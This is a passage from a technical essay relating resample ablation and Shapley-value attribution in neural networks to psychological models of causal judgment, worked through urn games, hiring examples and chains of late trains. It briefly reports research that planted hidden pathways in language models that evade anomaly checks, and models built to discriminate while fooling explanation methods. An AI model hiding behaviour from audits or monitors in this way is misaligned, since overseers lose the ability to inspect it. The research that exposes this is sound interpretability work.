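Neither use corresponds to the intermediate values of s that Quillien and Lucas and Rehder and colleagues fitted to people's judgments. An intermediate version is easy to write down, but it has a flaw. If the whole prompt counts as one exogenous variable, the stability rule keeps the entire prompt with probability s and otherwise draws a different one. As long as the donors are always fresh draws, the average change is then

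s × (average change on the fixed prompt) + (1 − s) × (average change over the dataset).

This is the all-or-nothing copying rule that failed in Quillien and Lucas's experiments. To imitate the rule that succeeded, an experimenter would have to split the prompt into parts that can vary independently, such as the landmark and the language in the Colosseum example, and then keep or redraw each part separately.

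### Why correlation is not a shortcut inside a network

In the urn game, the effect size equals the correlation between cause and outcome, so we can compute it without simulating twin worlds. This holds only if there is no confounding, which means that the outcome is as probable when we observe the cause as when we bring it about. Formally, Pr(E|C) = Pr(E|do(C)), where "do" marks an intervention.

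Components of a network almost never satisfy this condition. They all get their activations from the same input, which also affects the output through every other component. A head can therefore correlate strongly with an answer it does not help produce.

Suppose that a dataset has 100 prompts and that two heads in the same layer are each either on or off. The network answers "Rome" whenever head A is on. No later part of the network uses head B, but B tends to be on for the same prompts as A:

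| Head A | Head B | Number of prompts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 45 | Rome |
| On | Off | 5 | Rome |
| Off | On | 5 | Other |
| Off | Off | 45 | Other |

The network answers "Rome" on 90% of the prompts where B is on and 10% of those where it is off. Resampling B never changes the answer, so ΔE/ΔC is zero in every pair and so is the effect size. This is the right result, whereas the correlation between B and the answer, which is 0.8, would make B look like an important cause. When the experimenter resamples A, half of the draws change its state, and each of those changes the answer. The average ΔE/ΔC is 1 and the standard deviations of A and the answer are both 0.5, so the effect size is 1.

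Quillien and Barlev faced the same problem in their study of the 2020 US presidential election. They needed a measure that would not credit one event with causing another just because the two occur together, as thunder and lightning do. The causes in their study were Joe Biden's wins in individual states, and these are correlated because states share demographics and other features. In one of the two election forecasts they used, the correlation between winning Wisconsin and winning Michigan was .79. For each simulated election, they redrew the result in one state according to Biden's overall chance of winning there, held every other state constant, and checked whether he still won the presidency.

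This is very close to overwriting one head while the other heads in its layer keep the activations they had on x. Whatever makes the states' results move together corresponds to the prompt. The resulting scores accurately predicted how strongly 207 Americans agreed that Biden won the presidency because he won a given state.

*Supplementary Information for ‘Causal judgment in the wild’* also defines a "naïve" version of the model that uses the plain correlation. The two versions agree when causes are unconfounded, as they were in earlier experiments, so those experiments could not show whether people work out the effects of interventions or rely on correlation as a rule of thumb. An experimenter studying a network doesn't need the rule of thumb because she can carry out the intervention.

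However, redrawing one variable independently of the others creates combinations that would rarely or never occur naturally. In a twin election, Biden may lose Wisconsin while winning all the states that resemble it. A network may process one head's activation from a prompt about Paris alongside others from a prompt about Rome. Li and Janson distinguish the harm of deleting information from the harm of inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing.

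To estimate the share of each, they searched for the constant replacement that damaged the predictions least. A constant carries no information about the input either, so any extra damage from resampling must come from spoofing. For the median component on the name-tracking task in GPT-2 small, the best constant did only 17.7% as much damage as resampling. The drop in performance from a resample ablation is a causal effect of the swap, but most of it may not measure what the component contributed.

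### From an average drop to an effect size

For a simple kind of cause, a short calculation converts one score into the other. Let the cause C be 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability that it occurs. Let W stand for everything else that affects the outcome, and f(C,W) for the outcome. The background W must be independent of C, as the second box is independent of the first in the urn game. The average effect of switching the cause on is

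β = average of f(1,W) − f(0,W).

Philosophers know β as Ellery Eells's difference measure. *Foundations for a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (Sprenger, 2016) derives it from plausible requirements for a measure of causal strength, but also argues that no single measure can satisfy every natural requirement.

Now suppose that the cause occurred and an experimenter resamples it. With probability p the new value is also 1, and nothing changes. With probability 1 − p the new value is 0, and the outcome falls by f(1,W) − f(0,W), which averages β. The average drop D is therefore

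D = (1 − p)β.

The effect size model uses the same β but multiplies it by a different factor. Every pair in which the cause changes has an average ΔE/ΔC of β, whichever way the change goes, so

k = β × σ(C)/σ(E), where σ(C) = √[p(1 − p)].

Substituting D/(1 − p) for β gives the conversion:

k = D/σ(E) × √[p/(1 − p)].

In the urn game under the AND rule, green has a β of 0.4 and a probability of 0.1, which makes the average drop 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. This is easy to check. A player who has drawn green wins 40% of the time, and after a redraw from the first box the chance is 4%. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table, which also shows the drop when the actual round stays fixed and only the tested ball changes:

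| Quantity | AND, green | AND, blue | OR, green | OR, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average drop, other ball varies | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average drop, actual round fixed | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect size, s = 0 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

The fixed-round drops equal the first term of the necessity-sufficiency formula, (1 − SP(C)) × Necessity, when the sampling propensities are the true chances. Resampling a cause that occurred while holding its background fixed tests whether the cause was necessary, and this test contributes to the drop only when the draw removes the cause. Resample ablation on one prompt is therefore closer to the necessity-sufficiency model than to the effect size model, at least when the cause and outcome are binary.

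With a varying background, both the drop and the effect size indicate that green mattered more under AND. Under OR, the two balls have the same average drop, because either one guarantees a win and redrawing it returns the player to the original 46% chance. But the effect size is larger for blue, entirely because of the factor √[p/(1 − p)], which is larger for the more probable cause.

The calculation applies only to cases where the cause occurred. In cases where it was absent, resampling switches it on with probability p, and the outcome rises by pβ on average. Over all cases, the gains and losses cancel:

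p × (1 − p)β − (1 − p) × pβ = 0.

Averaging the raw change in one fixed output over a dataset could therefore give zero for a component that mattered a great deal. The effect size model avoids this by dividing by the change in the cause, which reverses the sign of the gains. McGrath and colleagues avoid it by tracking the token the intact model preferred on each prompt, and Li and Janson avoid it by measuring the distance from the intact model's predictions.

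Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a network. Suppose that the network with the two heads from the earlier table now answers "Rome" only when both are on. Head A is on for half of all prompts, so switching B on has an average effect of 0.5, and the formula predicts a drop of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The actual drop is 0.45 because A is on for 90% of the prompts where B is on, so removing B does more damage there than it would on an average prompt.

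The formula still works if we replace β with the average effect among the cases where the cause occurred, which is 0.9 in this example. The effect size algorithm switches the cause off as often as it switches it on, so it gives equal weight to this average and to the average effect among the cases where the cause was absent, which is 0.1. The drop and the effect size therefore use different averages, and no factor that depends only on p and the standard deviations can convert one into the other.

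## Where the replacement values come from

Resample ablation matches the effect size model only if the dataset reflects what a person expects. The urn game meets this condition, but in other cases the replacement values drawn from data can differ from the alternatives a person imagines based on how normal they are.

### What a dataset can capture

A dataset captures at most what is statistically normal. Many datasets in interpretability research do not capture even that, because researchers build the prompts from templates. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) test subject-verb agreement with 47 pairs of nouns, using prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The two forms are equally common in such a dataset, whatever their share in ordinary English. A random donor therefore reflects the design of the test much more than what a reader would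 expect.

The frequencies affect results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a copying task and varied how common the copied tokens were in the training data. They then searched for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that reproduce most of a model's performance on a task. Rare tokens led to larger circuits with different connections. Yet connections found with one frequency band also helped with the others, and a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. The choice of inputs changed which circuits the search found, but there was no reliable sign that the models computed anything differently.

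### Norms that behave like probabilities

The alternatives people consider also reflect how they think things ought to go. Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments that change a rule but not how often people perform the action. In one version of the pen experiment that Icard and Knobe discuss, assistants and professors both usually take pens from the receptionist's desk. Participants tend to say that the professor caused the shortage if the department forbids professors to take pens, but are less inclined to say so if it allows them to. In another study, people with opposite moral views on abortion or euthanasia also reached opposite views about what someone who performed the act had caused.

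Whether one person breaks a rule also affects how much causal credit another person's action gets. Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same moment and set off a motion detector that needs two people. Participants see Suzy as less of a cause if Billy was not supposed to be there. If one person is enough to trigger the detector, Billy's permission makes no difference to Suzy's rating. Ratings of the coin flip depended on the odds of the dice roll in the same way.

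The reversal under OR rules is even stronger evidence. When either of two actions is enough to produce the outcome, as with the faulty computer that deletes emails, people rate the rule-breaker as less of a cause. A low sampling propensity for forbidden actions predicts this, whereas a general tendency to blame rule-breakers would raise their causal ratings whatever the structure of the case. Icard and Knobe derived the prediction from their model and report that further experiments confirmed it for both kinds of norm.

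Norms of proper functioning have a similar effect, as Gill and colleagues found with their wires and organs. People also tend to imagine undoing the most recent of several events, and a table of frequencies doesn't record their order. Goals matter too, since someone watching another person work on a puzzle will probably think of good moves because she wants the solution, whether or not she expects the other person to find them.

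### What a norm-weighted distribution would need

The obvious way to build norms into a reference distribution is to multiply each value's frequency by a weight for how proper it is. This fails in the version of the pen experiment where professors always take pens. The proper alternative, a professor leaving the pens alone, has a frequency of zero, and no weight can raise it. A mixture avoids the problem:

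SP(r) = (1 − λ) × P(r) + λ × N(r).

Here P(r) is the frequency of the value r in the data, N(r) is its probability in a world where everyone acts as they should, and λ is the weight on norms. In that experiment, assistants may take pens but never do. Suppose N makes an assistant equally likely to take or leave a pen. The sampling propensity of taking one is then 1 − λ for the professor and λ/2 for the assistant. On these assumptions, the professor gets more credit only if his propensity is lower, which requires λ > 2/3, or more than twice as much weight on norms as on frequencies.

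Icard and Knobe leave open how people combine the two, so the mixture is only one candidate. To use it, an experimenter would have to measure N and λ separately from the causal judgments she wants to predict. These measurements could come from a kind of study Icard and Knobe cite, in which participants rate counterfactuals as more relevant when they conform to norms. The results on abortion and euthanasia suggest that groups with different values would need different distributions.

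Networks pose a further difficulty because there are no norms for what an attention head's activation ought to be. Norms do apply to the situations that texts describe, so the experimenter could weight each donor text by how well its situation fits those norms, then use whatever activation the text produces. This would make resample ablation norm-weighted.

### Five reference distributions

Most existing methods don't use prescriptive norms and draw replacement values from simpler distributions. Let P be the distribution of inputs in the data, Pᵢ the distribution of variable i on its own (its marginal distribution), and S the coalition of variables that keep their actual values.

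| Type of draw | Probability of the reference r |
|---|---|
| Joint | P(r₁, …, r_M) |
| Independent | P₁(r₁) × … × P_M(r_M) |
| Conditional | P(r given that r agrees with x on S) |
| Uniform | The same for every possible input |
| Matched counterfactual | 1 for one chosen input π(x), 0 for all others |

A joint draw takes all the replacement values from one randomly chosen case, so they fit with one another, though not necessarily with the kept values. Independent draws take each value from a different case. A conditional draw uses only cases that share the kept values. A matched counterfactual is a single input someone picked for comparison, such as the Louvre sentence for the Colosseum sentence.

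The choice between joint and independent draws also comes up when an experimenter resamples several components at once. Redwood Research considers a network with four unimportant activations and asks whether to take them from one donor input, two or four. It regards all three experiments as reasonable but says they test slightly different claims. Using four donors tests the claim that even the relationships among the activations do not matter. Redwood does not give every unimportant part its own donor, partly because the sampling would then depend on how one divides the network into parts.

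*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) writes several of these options as one formula by drawing the reference r with a probability p(r|x) that can depend on the actual input x. If p does not depend on x, the references are ordinary draws from a dataset. If p puts all its weight on one r, the reference is a matched counterfactual. The stability rule from psychology also fits this form, because it makes each imagined value depend on the actual one.

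### The hiring example in full

Merrick and Taly compare four kinds of draw for the moving company. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. Besides the original system, which requires both features, they consider one that accepts all men and ignores lifting. Each feature's Shapley value for a man who lifts well depends on the source of the replacements:

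| Draws | Men-only system: male | Men-only system: lifting | Two-condition system: male | Two-condition system: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Joint | 0.10 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Independent | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Conditional draws give lifting half the credit in a system that does not use it. The average score is 0.9, the share of men. If the analyst fixes only "good lifter" and draws the other values from applicants who lift well, every draw is a man and the average rises to 1. The Shapley value therefore credits lifting for the information it gives about sex.

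Some researchers want scores to reflect indirect influence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites the view that indirect influence can expose proxies, as in redlining, where lenders used neighborhood as a stand-in for race. But conditional scores also depend on how the analyst lists the features. Adding an exact copy of one feature can change the scores of the others even though the predictions stay the same.

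The remaining kinds of draw give no credit to a feature the system ignores, but they can create impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the other two. Replacing only the third breaks that relationship, and the model has learned nothing about such cases. A dishonest designer can exploit this. Other researchers have built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave fairly on the unrealistic ones the explanation method produces, so the explanation doesn't reveal the discrimination.

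In the two-condition system, joint and independent draws both give the rarer feature more credit, and by the same amount. For independent draws, let m be the share of men and l the share of good lifters. Restoring "male" first raises the average score from ml to l, and restoring it second raises the score from m to 1. Its Shapley value is the average of these two gains, ½(1 − m)(1 + l), and the value for lifting is ½(1 − l)(1 + m). Subtracting the value for "male" from the value for lifting leaves m − l, so the gap in credit equals the gap in frequency, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

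This is abnormal inflation, although nobody designed the method to imitate people. The method doesn't match people's judgments for OR rules, where either feature is enough. Restoring one feature would raise the score to 1, and then restoring the other would add nothing, whatever their frequencies. The two would therefore get equal credit, whereas people give the rarer cause less.

### An artifact or the point of the judgment?

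Merrick and Taly regard the 0.4 gap as an artifact of the applicant pool. Their case is strongest when the goal is to inspect the system itself. The two-condition system rejects every woman, yet an auditor who saw a score of 0.075 for "male" might conclude that sex hardly mattered. If men made up 99% of applicants, perhaps because women had stopped applying, independent draws would reduce the score to 0.0075, even though the system would still reject every woman.

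According to Quillien, the same dependence on frequency lets causal judgment pick out causes that generalize. Among applicants like these, changing someone's lifting ability would change the decision in 90% of cases, because 90% of them are men, while changing someone's sex would change it in only 50%. If the two features were independent, the effect sizes would be 0.90 for lifting and 0.30 for being male. Someone who learns that this man succeeded because he lifts well learns something that applies to most of the other applicants.

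The forest fire example supports Quillien's side. A uniform distribution would make the hiring scores equal, but it would also make a world without oxygen as likely as a world with it. Lightning and oxygen would then be equally important, which almost nobody believes. Merrick and Taly themselves found a similar problem with uniform draws when they explained a model's prediction of whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The person, like more than 90% of people in the data, had no capital gains. Uniform draws almost always gave the comparison cases some capital gains, so that feature received a score of −0.79, compared with −0.03 when the comparison cases came from the data.

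The two sides disagree more about what the score is for than about the arithmetic. An auditor wants to know how the system would treat people, including those who seldom apply. Someone deciding what to learn from a success wants a cause that will matter again under ordinary conditions. Equal weights suit the hiring audit and frequencies suit the fire example, so no single distribution can serve both purposes.

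### Norm theory and contrastive questions

Merrick and Taly do not recommend uniform draws either. They want the person asking for an explanation to choose the references. In support, they cite Kahneman and Miller's norm theory, in which each event brings to mind its own standard of comparison. Explanations are contrastive in the same way, because a person who asks why something surprising happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something more normal.

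A student who asks why grading software gave her essay a B+ probably wants to know why it did not get an A−, so only essays with an A− are relevant references. Merrick and Taly apply this idea to a rejected loan applicant with a predicted default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, his credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each contributed about 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both comparisons, but the second showed that the other three features also separated him from the people who got loans.

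Mixing all the references can also hide a strong influence, because positive and negative contributions cancel out in the average. For a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour, the time of day contributed only 3 rentals on average, yet it was the most important feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It contributed +140 against one group of reference hours, with an average prediction of 28 rentals, and −247 against another, with an average of 375.

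Norm theory supports the idea that an explanation depends on its references, but not the complaint about frequency. Kahneman and Miller's own work, which Icard and Knobe cite, is part of the evidence that people tend to imagine common alternatives. A theory of what comes to mind therefore gives common cases extra weight unless the question rules them out.

The hiring audit shows why an explicit question is sometimes necessary. The most revealing comparison is with a woman who lifts just as well, because "male" then accounts for the entire difference in score. No such woman is in the data, so a joint draw never uses her as a reference, but someone who thinks women should have the same chance at the job can easily imagine her.

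Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, turns this kind of choice into a procedure. The person asking specifies a comparison outcome, the features to hold fixed and the distribution for the rest, and the method computes Shapley values from cases that fit. For example, an applicant can compare herself only with people of similar age and income, which sets the credit for those two features to zero. Watson argues that marginal, conditional and interventional draws each answer a different question, and that none is better in general. Interventional draws follow the causal effects of the kept features on the others. The procedure uses decision theory to represent the asker's beliefs and goals. It could represent moral preferences in the same way, but someone would have to state them, whereas people apply norms without being asked.

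### Zero, the mean and the best constant

A constant replacement is formally a reference distribution with all its weight on one value, but it falls outside the family because the variable may never take that value. The average draw from the first box in the urn game is a tenth of a green ball, and the average applicant to the moving company is 90% male, but nobody imagines either as an alternative.

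*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits an activation into an average μ and a deviation δ(x) that depends on the input. Setting the component to zero removes both, while setting it to the mean removes only δ(x). Resampling replaces δ(x) with the deviation from another input, giving μ + δ(x′). If everything after the component were linear, the mean and the resampled values would have the same average effect on the output, but networks are not linear, so the effects can differ.

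Redwood Research gives two examples of how constant replacement values mislead. In the first, a model that predicts numbers gives larger answers when an unimportant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation therefore makes the component look useful where the model usually guesses too high and harmful where it usually guesses too low. In the second, a model was trained with components randomly switched off. It normally uses components 1 and 2, but falls back on component 3 if component 2 outputs zero. Zero ablation activates this backup and makes component 2 look useless. Resampling makes component 2 appear to work but gives it the wrong content, so the backup stays off and performance drops.

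Li and Janson prefer a constant anyway, because they ask how well the model could have done without the component. Their optimal ablation uses the value

a* = the a that minimizes the average of L(f(X; a), f(X)),

where f(X; a) is the output on input X with the component set to a, and L measures how far that output is from the intact one. A short proof shows that resampling can never do less damage than this. When the replacement is independent of the input, the average loss from resampling is an average of the losses from many constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member.

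### How natural values can mislead

Li and Janson illustrate spoofing with a network in which only one component distinguishes between two possible inputs. Without that information, the network can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2. Replacing the component's activation with its activation on the other input makes the network give the wrong answer a probability of 100%, so the loss is infinite.

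For a counterfactual measure, treating the input as though it were a different one is not entirely a mistake, even if it exaggerates how much information the component supplied. A person who imagines a black ball in place of the green one works out what a black ball would have led to. She does not imagine having no information about the draw, so this substitution is part of what the effect size model measures.

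Spoofing is harder to justify when the replacement and the rest of the network's activity form an unnatural combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen even when every replacement value is natural on its own. Suppose that a network's activations have two coordinates and fill a disk of radius r. Measured from the center, one input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from the first input and the second coordinate from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the center and therefore outside the disk. This can happen with every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, because in such a box any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the other.

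Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates pathways the network does not normally use. To test whether researchers could tell the two apart, Liu and Chen planted pathways in four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond to unusual internal states. On a task about pronouns, simple measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying interventions that got the expected answer through a planted pathway, because those interventions were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others. A replacement can therefore look normal where the experimenter inserts it and still have abnormal effects in later layers.

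It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of intervention on the subject-verb task. That type searches for a direction that produces the desired answer while avoiding the direction the model normally uses, so it is much more likely than a random donor to find a hidden pathway.

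### How much the choice matters in practice

A matched counterfactual prompt reduces the conflict, since most of the donor sentence is identical to the original. On the name-tracking task, Li and Janson found that, for the median component, the best constant did 88.9% as much damage as a matched swap, 33.0% as much as the mean and 11.1% as much as zero. The matched swap may come this close to the best constant partly because the matched activation still carries some correct information about the prompt. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, circuits found with matched prompts scored better than circuits found with mean or optimal ablation.

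But the choice of matched prompt also determines what the experimenter can find. For multiple-choice questions, MIB changed the option labels from letters to numbers, which unintentionally made the labels the contrast being tested. According to *Query Circuits* (2025), the resulting circuits mostly match labels and contain little of the reasoning that connects a question to its answer. The effect can also be mild. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of counterfactual sequence in a protein model and found that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism.

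Rankings of individual components are more sensitive to the source of the replacement values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how well single ablations identify backup heads in GPT-2, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled activations, 0.699 with random noise of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. All four did much worse than the paper's method, which takes other ablations into account and scored at least 0.941 with every type of replacement. Ablating one component at a time therefore limited the identification of backup heads more than the source of the values did.

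Some broader findings hold whether activations are replaced with zeros or means. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that, with either constant, ablating the heads and larger blocks in one task's circuit often harms an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit does. These results do not show what would happen with resampled activations.

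## Which variables are replaced

A cause's score also depends on which variables are replaced. The effect size model intervenes on a single cause and lets everything else follow from the exogenous variables. Ablating several components overwrites several endogenous variables, which then no longer depend on their own causes.

### Three late trains

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of three trains. A delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. The trains form a chain with an input (A), a middle component (B) and an output (C).

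Suppose that A is late on half of all days. B is late whenever A is, and also whenever it has trouble of its own, which happens on one day in five regardless of A. C is late whenever B is. A's delay and B's own trouble are exogenous, while the delays of B and C are endogenous. Today A was late, B had no trouble of its own, and all three trains ran late. An analyst can redraw any of three variables:

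| Variable redrawn | Chance that C is still late | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| A's delay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B's delay | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B's own trouble | 1 | 0 |

Redrawing A's delay tests how much C's delay depended on A. Overwriting B's delay tests how much C's delay depended on B being late, whatever the reason. B is late on 60% of days, so it is late again in 60% of random draws. Redrawing B's own trouble tests how much B added to the delay it inherited. Today B added nothing, although C would have been on time if B had been.

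Janzing and colleagues call what B adds its "intrinsic contribution". They measure it by how much knowing about B's own trouble reduces uncertainty about the outcome. This reduction depends on what we already know, so they average it over every order in which we could learn the facts, which gives a Shapley value. If we measure uncertainty by variance, the variance of C's delay across all days is 0.24, of which A contributes 0.18 and B 0.06.

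Janzing and colleagues accept both ways of assigning credit. In another of their examples, three authors write a document, each adding a section before passing it on. The second author's intrinsic contribution is her own section. But she could also have changed the first author's section, so a reader might blame her for an error she left in it. Replacing the whole document she passes on measures this wider influence.

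The effect size model replaces the candidate cause, so it counts all of B's delay, including the part that came from A. With s = 0, B scores 1.00 and A scores 0.82. The drops in the table rank A above B because they are calculated with today's conditions held fixed and are not standardized.

There is little evidence on whether people judge chains this way. Quillien and Lucas used only direct causes in their experiments and left chains for later work. Rehder and colleagues did include a chain, from hormone A through B to D, and A was the hormone that participants credited more than predicted.

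The same study gives some evidence about which variables people vary. Besides the two models that start from background conditions, Rehder and colleagues tested one that starts from the actual mouse and moves directly between complete states of the four hormones. Its average correlation with each student's answers was .612, against about .675 for the other two. It was the best model for 10% of the students, while one of the other two was best for about 70%. This supports exogenous sampling but does not test ablation, because even the less successful model takes the causal links between the hormones into account.

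### Components have no trouble of their own

The prompt determines every activation in a network, so a component has no randomness of its own to resample and its intrinsic contribution is always zero. To give a component any credit, the experimenter has to overwrite its activation, as the counterfactual effect size model does with its candidate cause.

Suppose one head computes that the landmark is in Italy, and a second head copies this information to the place where the network uses it. If there is no other route, resampling either head causes the same drop, so the experiment shows where the information travels but not which head computed it.

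Resampling the input means running the network on another prompt, which changes every component at once. Geiger and colleagues use three terms from mediation analysis, the study of how an effect passes through intermediate variables, to separate the possibilities. For two inputs x and x′ and one component:

- The total effect is the change in the output when the whole input changes from x to x′.
- The indirect effect is the change when the input stays at x but the component takes its value for x′.
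- The direct effect is the change when the input becomes x′ but the component keeps its value for x.

Resampling the input averages total effects, while resampling the component averages indirect effects. The two changes in the output are identical if the component is the only route from input to output, but can differ greatly if there is another route. Suppose that half of all prompts mention Italian landmarks, and the network answers "Rome" if either the component or a second route signals Italy. On the Colosseum prompt, resampling the input reduces the chance of "Rome" by 0.5, but resampling the component has no effect because the second route still signals Italy.

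When an experimenter ablates more than one component, resample ablation differs from the psychological models. In the train example, overwriting both A and B with independent draws makes A late and B on time in 20% of cases, which can never happen on a real day because B waits for A. The new value of A also has no influence on C, since the overwritten B no longer responds to A. In the effect size model, by contrast, redrawing A as part of the background also changes B.

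Janzing and colleagues describe an intervention that avoids creating days with impossible combinations of delays. It keeps the rule that B waits for A and redraws only B's own sources of delay, so every combination of delays remains as common as before. The same intervention would leave a network component's activation unchanged, because the component has no randomness of its own to redraw.

### Two heads that always agree

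An experimenter who overwrites several components can draw their new values jointly or independently. Merrick and Taly point out that independent draws break the correlations among the replaced features and between those features and the ones that stay. In their hiring example, no woman is a good lifter, but independent draws produce a woman who is a good lifter 5% of the time. This lowers the average score from 0.5 to 0.45, so the credit to divide among a successful applicant's features rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

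The difference can be much larger for components that carry the same information. Suppose two heads in one layer both detect Italian landmarks, and both are on for the same half of the prompts. Both are on for the Colosseum prompt, and the experimenter replaces both. With a joint draw, the heads are either both on or both off, each with probability 0.5. With independent draws, each of the four combinations has probability 0.25, so exactly one head is on in half of the runs.

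The effect on the output depends on how later layers use the two heads. The table gives the drop in the chance of a certain output under three possible rules:

| The network gives the output if | Drop, joint draw | Drop, independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads are on | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| At least one head is on | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The heads agree | 0 | 0.50 |

A network with the "both" rule behaves exactly like one with the "at least one" rule on every real prompt, and the joint draw gives them the same score. Independent draws distinguish them, but only by creating states that neither network ever reaches. Under the third rule, the output never changes on real prompts, so the joint draw measures no effect. Independent draws show that the output depends on whether the heads agree.

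Half of the independent draws are irrelevant to measuring how much the network relies on the information in the two heads when it processes real text. That half is useful only for testing the stronger claim, described by Redwood Research, that the relationship between the heads does not matter either.

As the number of components grows, independent draws soon produce mostly unnatural states. With ten heads that always agree, only one independent draw in 512 gives a combination the network could produce. A joint draw keeps the replaced heads consistent with each other, but not with the heads that stay. If the experimenter replaces only one of two heads that always agree, they disagree in half of the runs, however she draws the value.

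Checking each component separately does not detect such states. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, records the mean and spread of each component's activations on ordinary inputs. It then measures each replacement's distance from the mean, allowing for correlations within the component, and flags those more than two standard deviations away. In the example, each head has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. On and off are both one standard deviation from the mean, so the check passes every draw, including those where the heads disagree.

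The library classifies the replacements it flags as harmless or pernicious by their effect on the output. It treats a replacement as probably pernicious if the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference under study. But we would also expect a large effect from ablating an important component, so this label alone cannot show that the replacement activated an unnatural pathway.

### Copying a whole situation at once

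A similar choice arises in psychology. The stability rule copies or redraws each variable separately, while Quillien and Lucas's whole-world copying rule copies all the variables together with probability s and otherwise redraws them all. Because the urns are independent, drawing new balls jointly gives the same probabilities as drawing them separately, so the two rules differ only in whether a single imagined round can mix copied and redrawn balls.

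Whole-world copying failed to reproduce people's judgments in Studies 2, 3 and 4. The *Supplementary Information* gives its predictions for s = 0.5 and reports the same pattern at other values. It failed because Quillien and Lucas calculated each draw's score by correlating the draw with winning across the imagined rounds. A copied round keeps the actual draw and result, and in a redrawn round neither depends on what happened, so nothing about the actual round except that draw and result can affect the correlation.

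In Study 2, for example, the 5% urn and the middle urn both gave colored balls, and the player won, whether or not the 95% urn also succeeded. Whole-world copying gives each of the two urns the same score in both versions, but people reversed their order:

| | 2a, middle urn | 2a, 5% urn | 2b, middle urn | 2b, 5% urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6.52 | 5.52 | 6.36 | 7.65 |
| Separate copying, s = 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
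| Whole-world copying, s = 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The same argument applies to the other two studies. In Study 3, people reversed their ranking of the orange draw and the unlikely purple draw when the likely purple draw failed, and this rule cannot predict that reversal. In Study 4, the rule predicts that the final position of the unreached flipper makes no difference, but people's ratings depended heavily on it.

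However, the failure is partly due to using correlation. Whole-world copying makes the urns succeed together in every copied round, a form of confounding that makes correlation differ from the effect of an intervention. The twin-world algorithm does take the third urn into account. With whole-world copying and s = 0.9, it gives the middle urn 0.48 and the 5% urn 0.34 in Study 2a. In Study 2b, it gives them 0.95 and 1.01, reversing the order as people did. It also gives the correct orders in Study 3. The published test therefore rules out whole-world copying combined with correlation, but not every model that copies whole situations.

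Quillien and Lucas tested one more rule, based on the idea that people imagine only the smallest changes. It keeps only the winning rounds and the losing rounds that are most similar to the actual one. In Study 2a, this leaves the actual round and rounds with exactly one colored ball. The correlations are then 0.97 for the 5% urn and 0.69 for the middle urn, although people rated the middle urn higher. Quillien and Lucas argue that a general preference for likely and similar situations is not enough to explain the judgments, but they do not conclude that the stability rule is the only one that could work.

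These results are evidence about people because the models are supposed to predict people's ratings. An interpretability experiment studies how a network produces its output, and human ratings of urns have no bearing on that. The urns are also independent by design, so any mixture of copied and redrawn balls could occur in a real round, whereas a mixture of activations from different prompts might not arise from any prompt. To choose between joint and independent draws, an experimenter needs to know which combinations of activations the network reaches and whether her claim is about those combinations.

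### Heads, neurons, features and directions

An experimenter can divide the same activations into heads, single neurons, features or directions (weighted combinations of neurons), and the scores can depend on which division they choose. Choosing new directions is like rotating the axes of a graph, which changes the coordinates of the points but doesn't move them.

Suppose that the two detectors of Italian landmarks are now neurons inside one head, with activations a and b, each 1 or 0. They always agree. A rotation replaces them with a shared direction, (a + b)/√2, and a difference direction, (a − b)/√2, which is always zero. Resampling one unit at a time on the Colosseum prompt gives these drops:

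| Unit resampled | Both neurons needed | Either neuron enough |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second neuron | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shared direction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Difference direction | 0 | 0 |
| Whole head | 0.50 | 0.50 |

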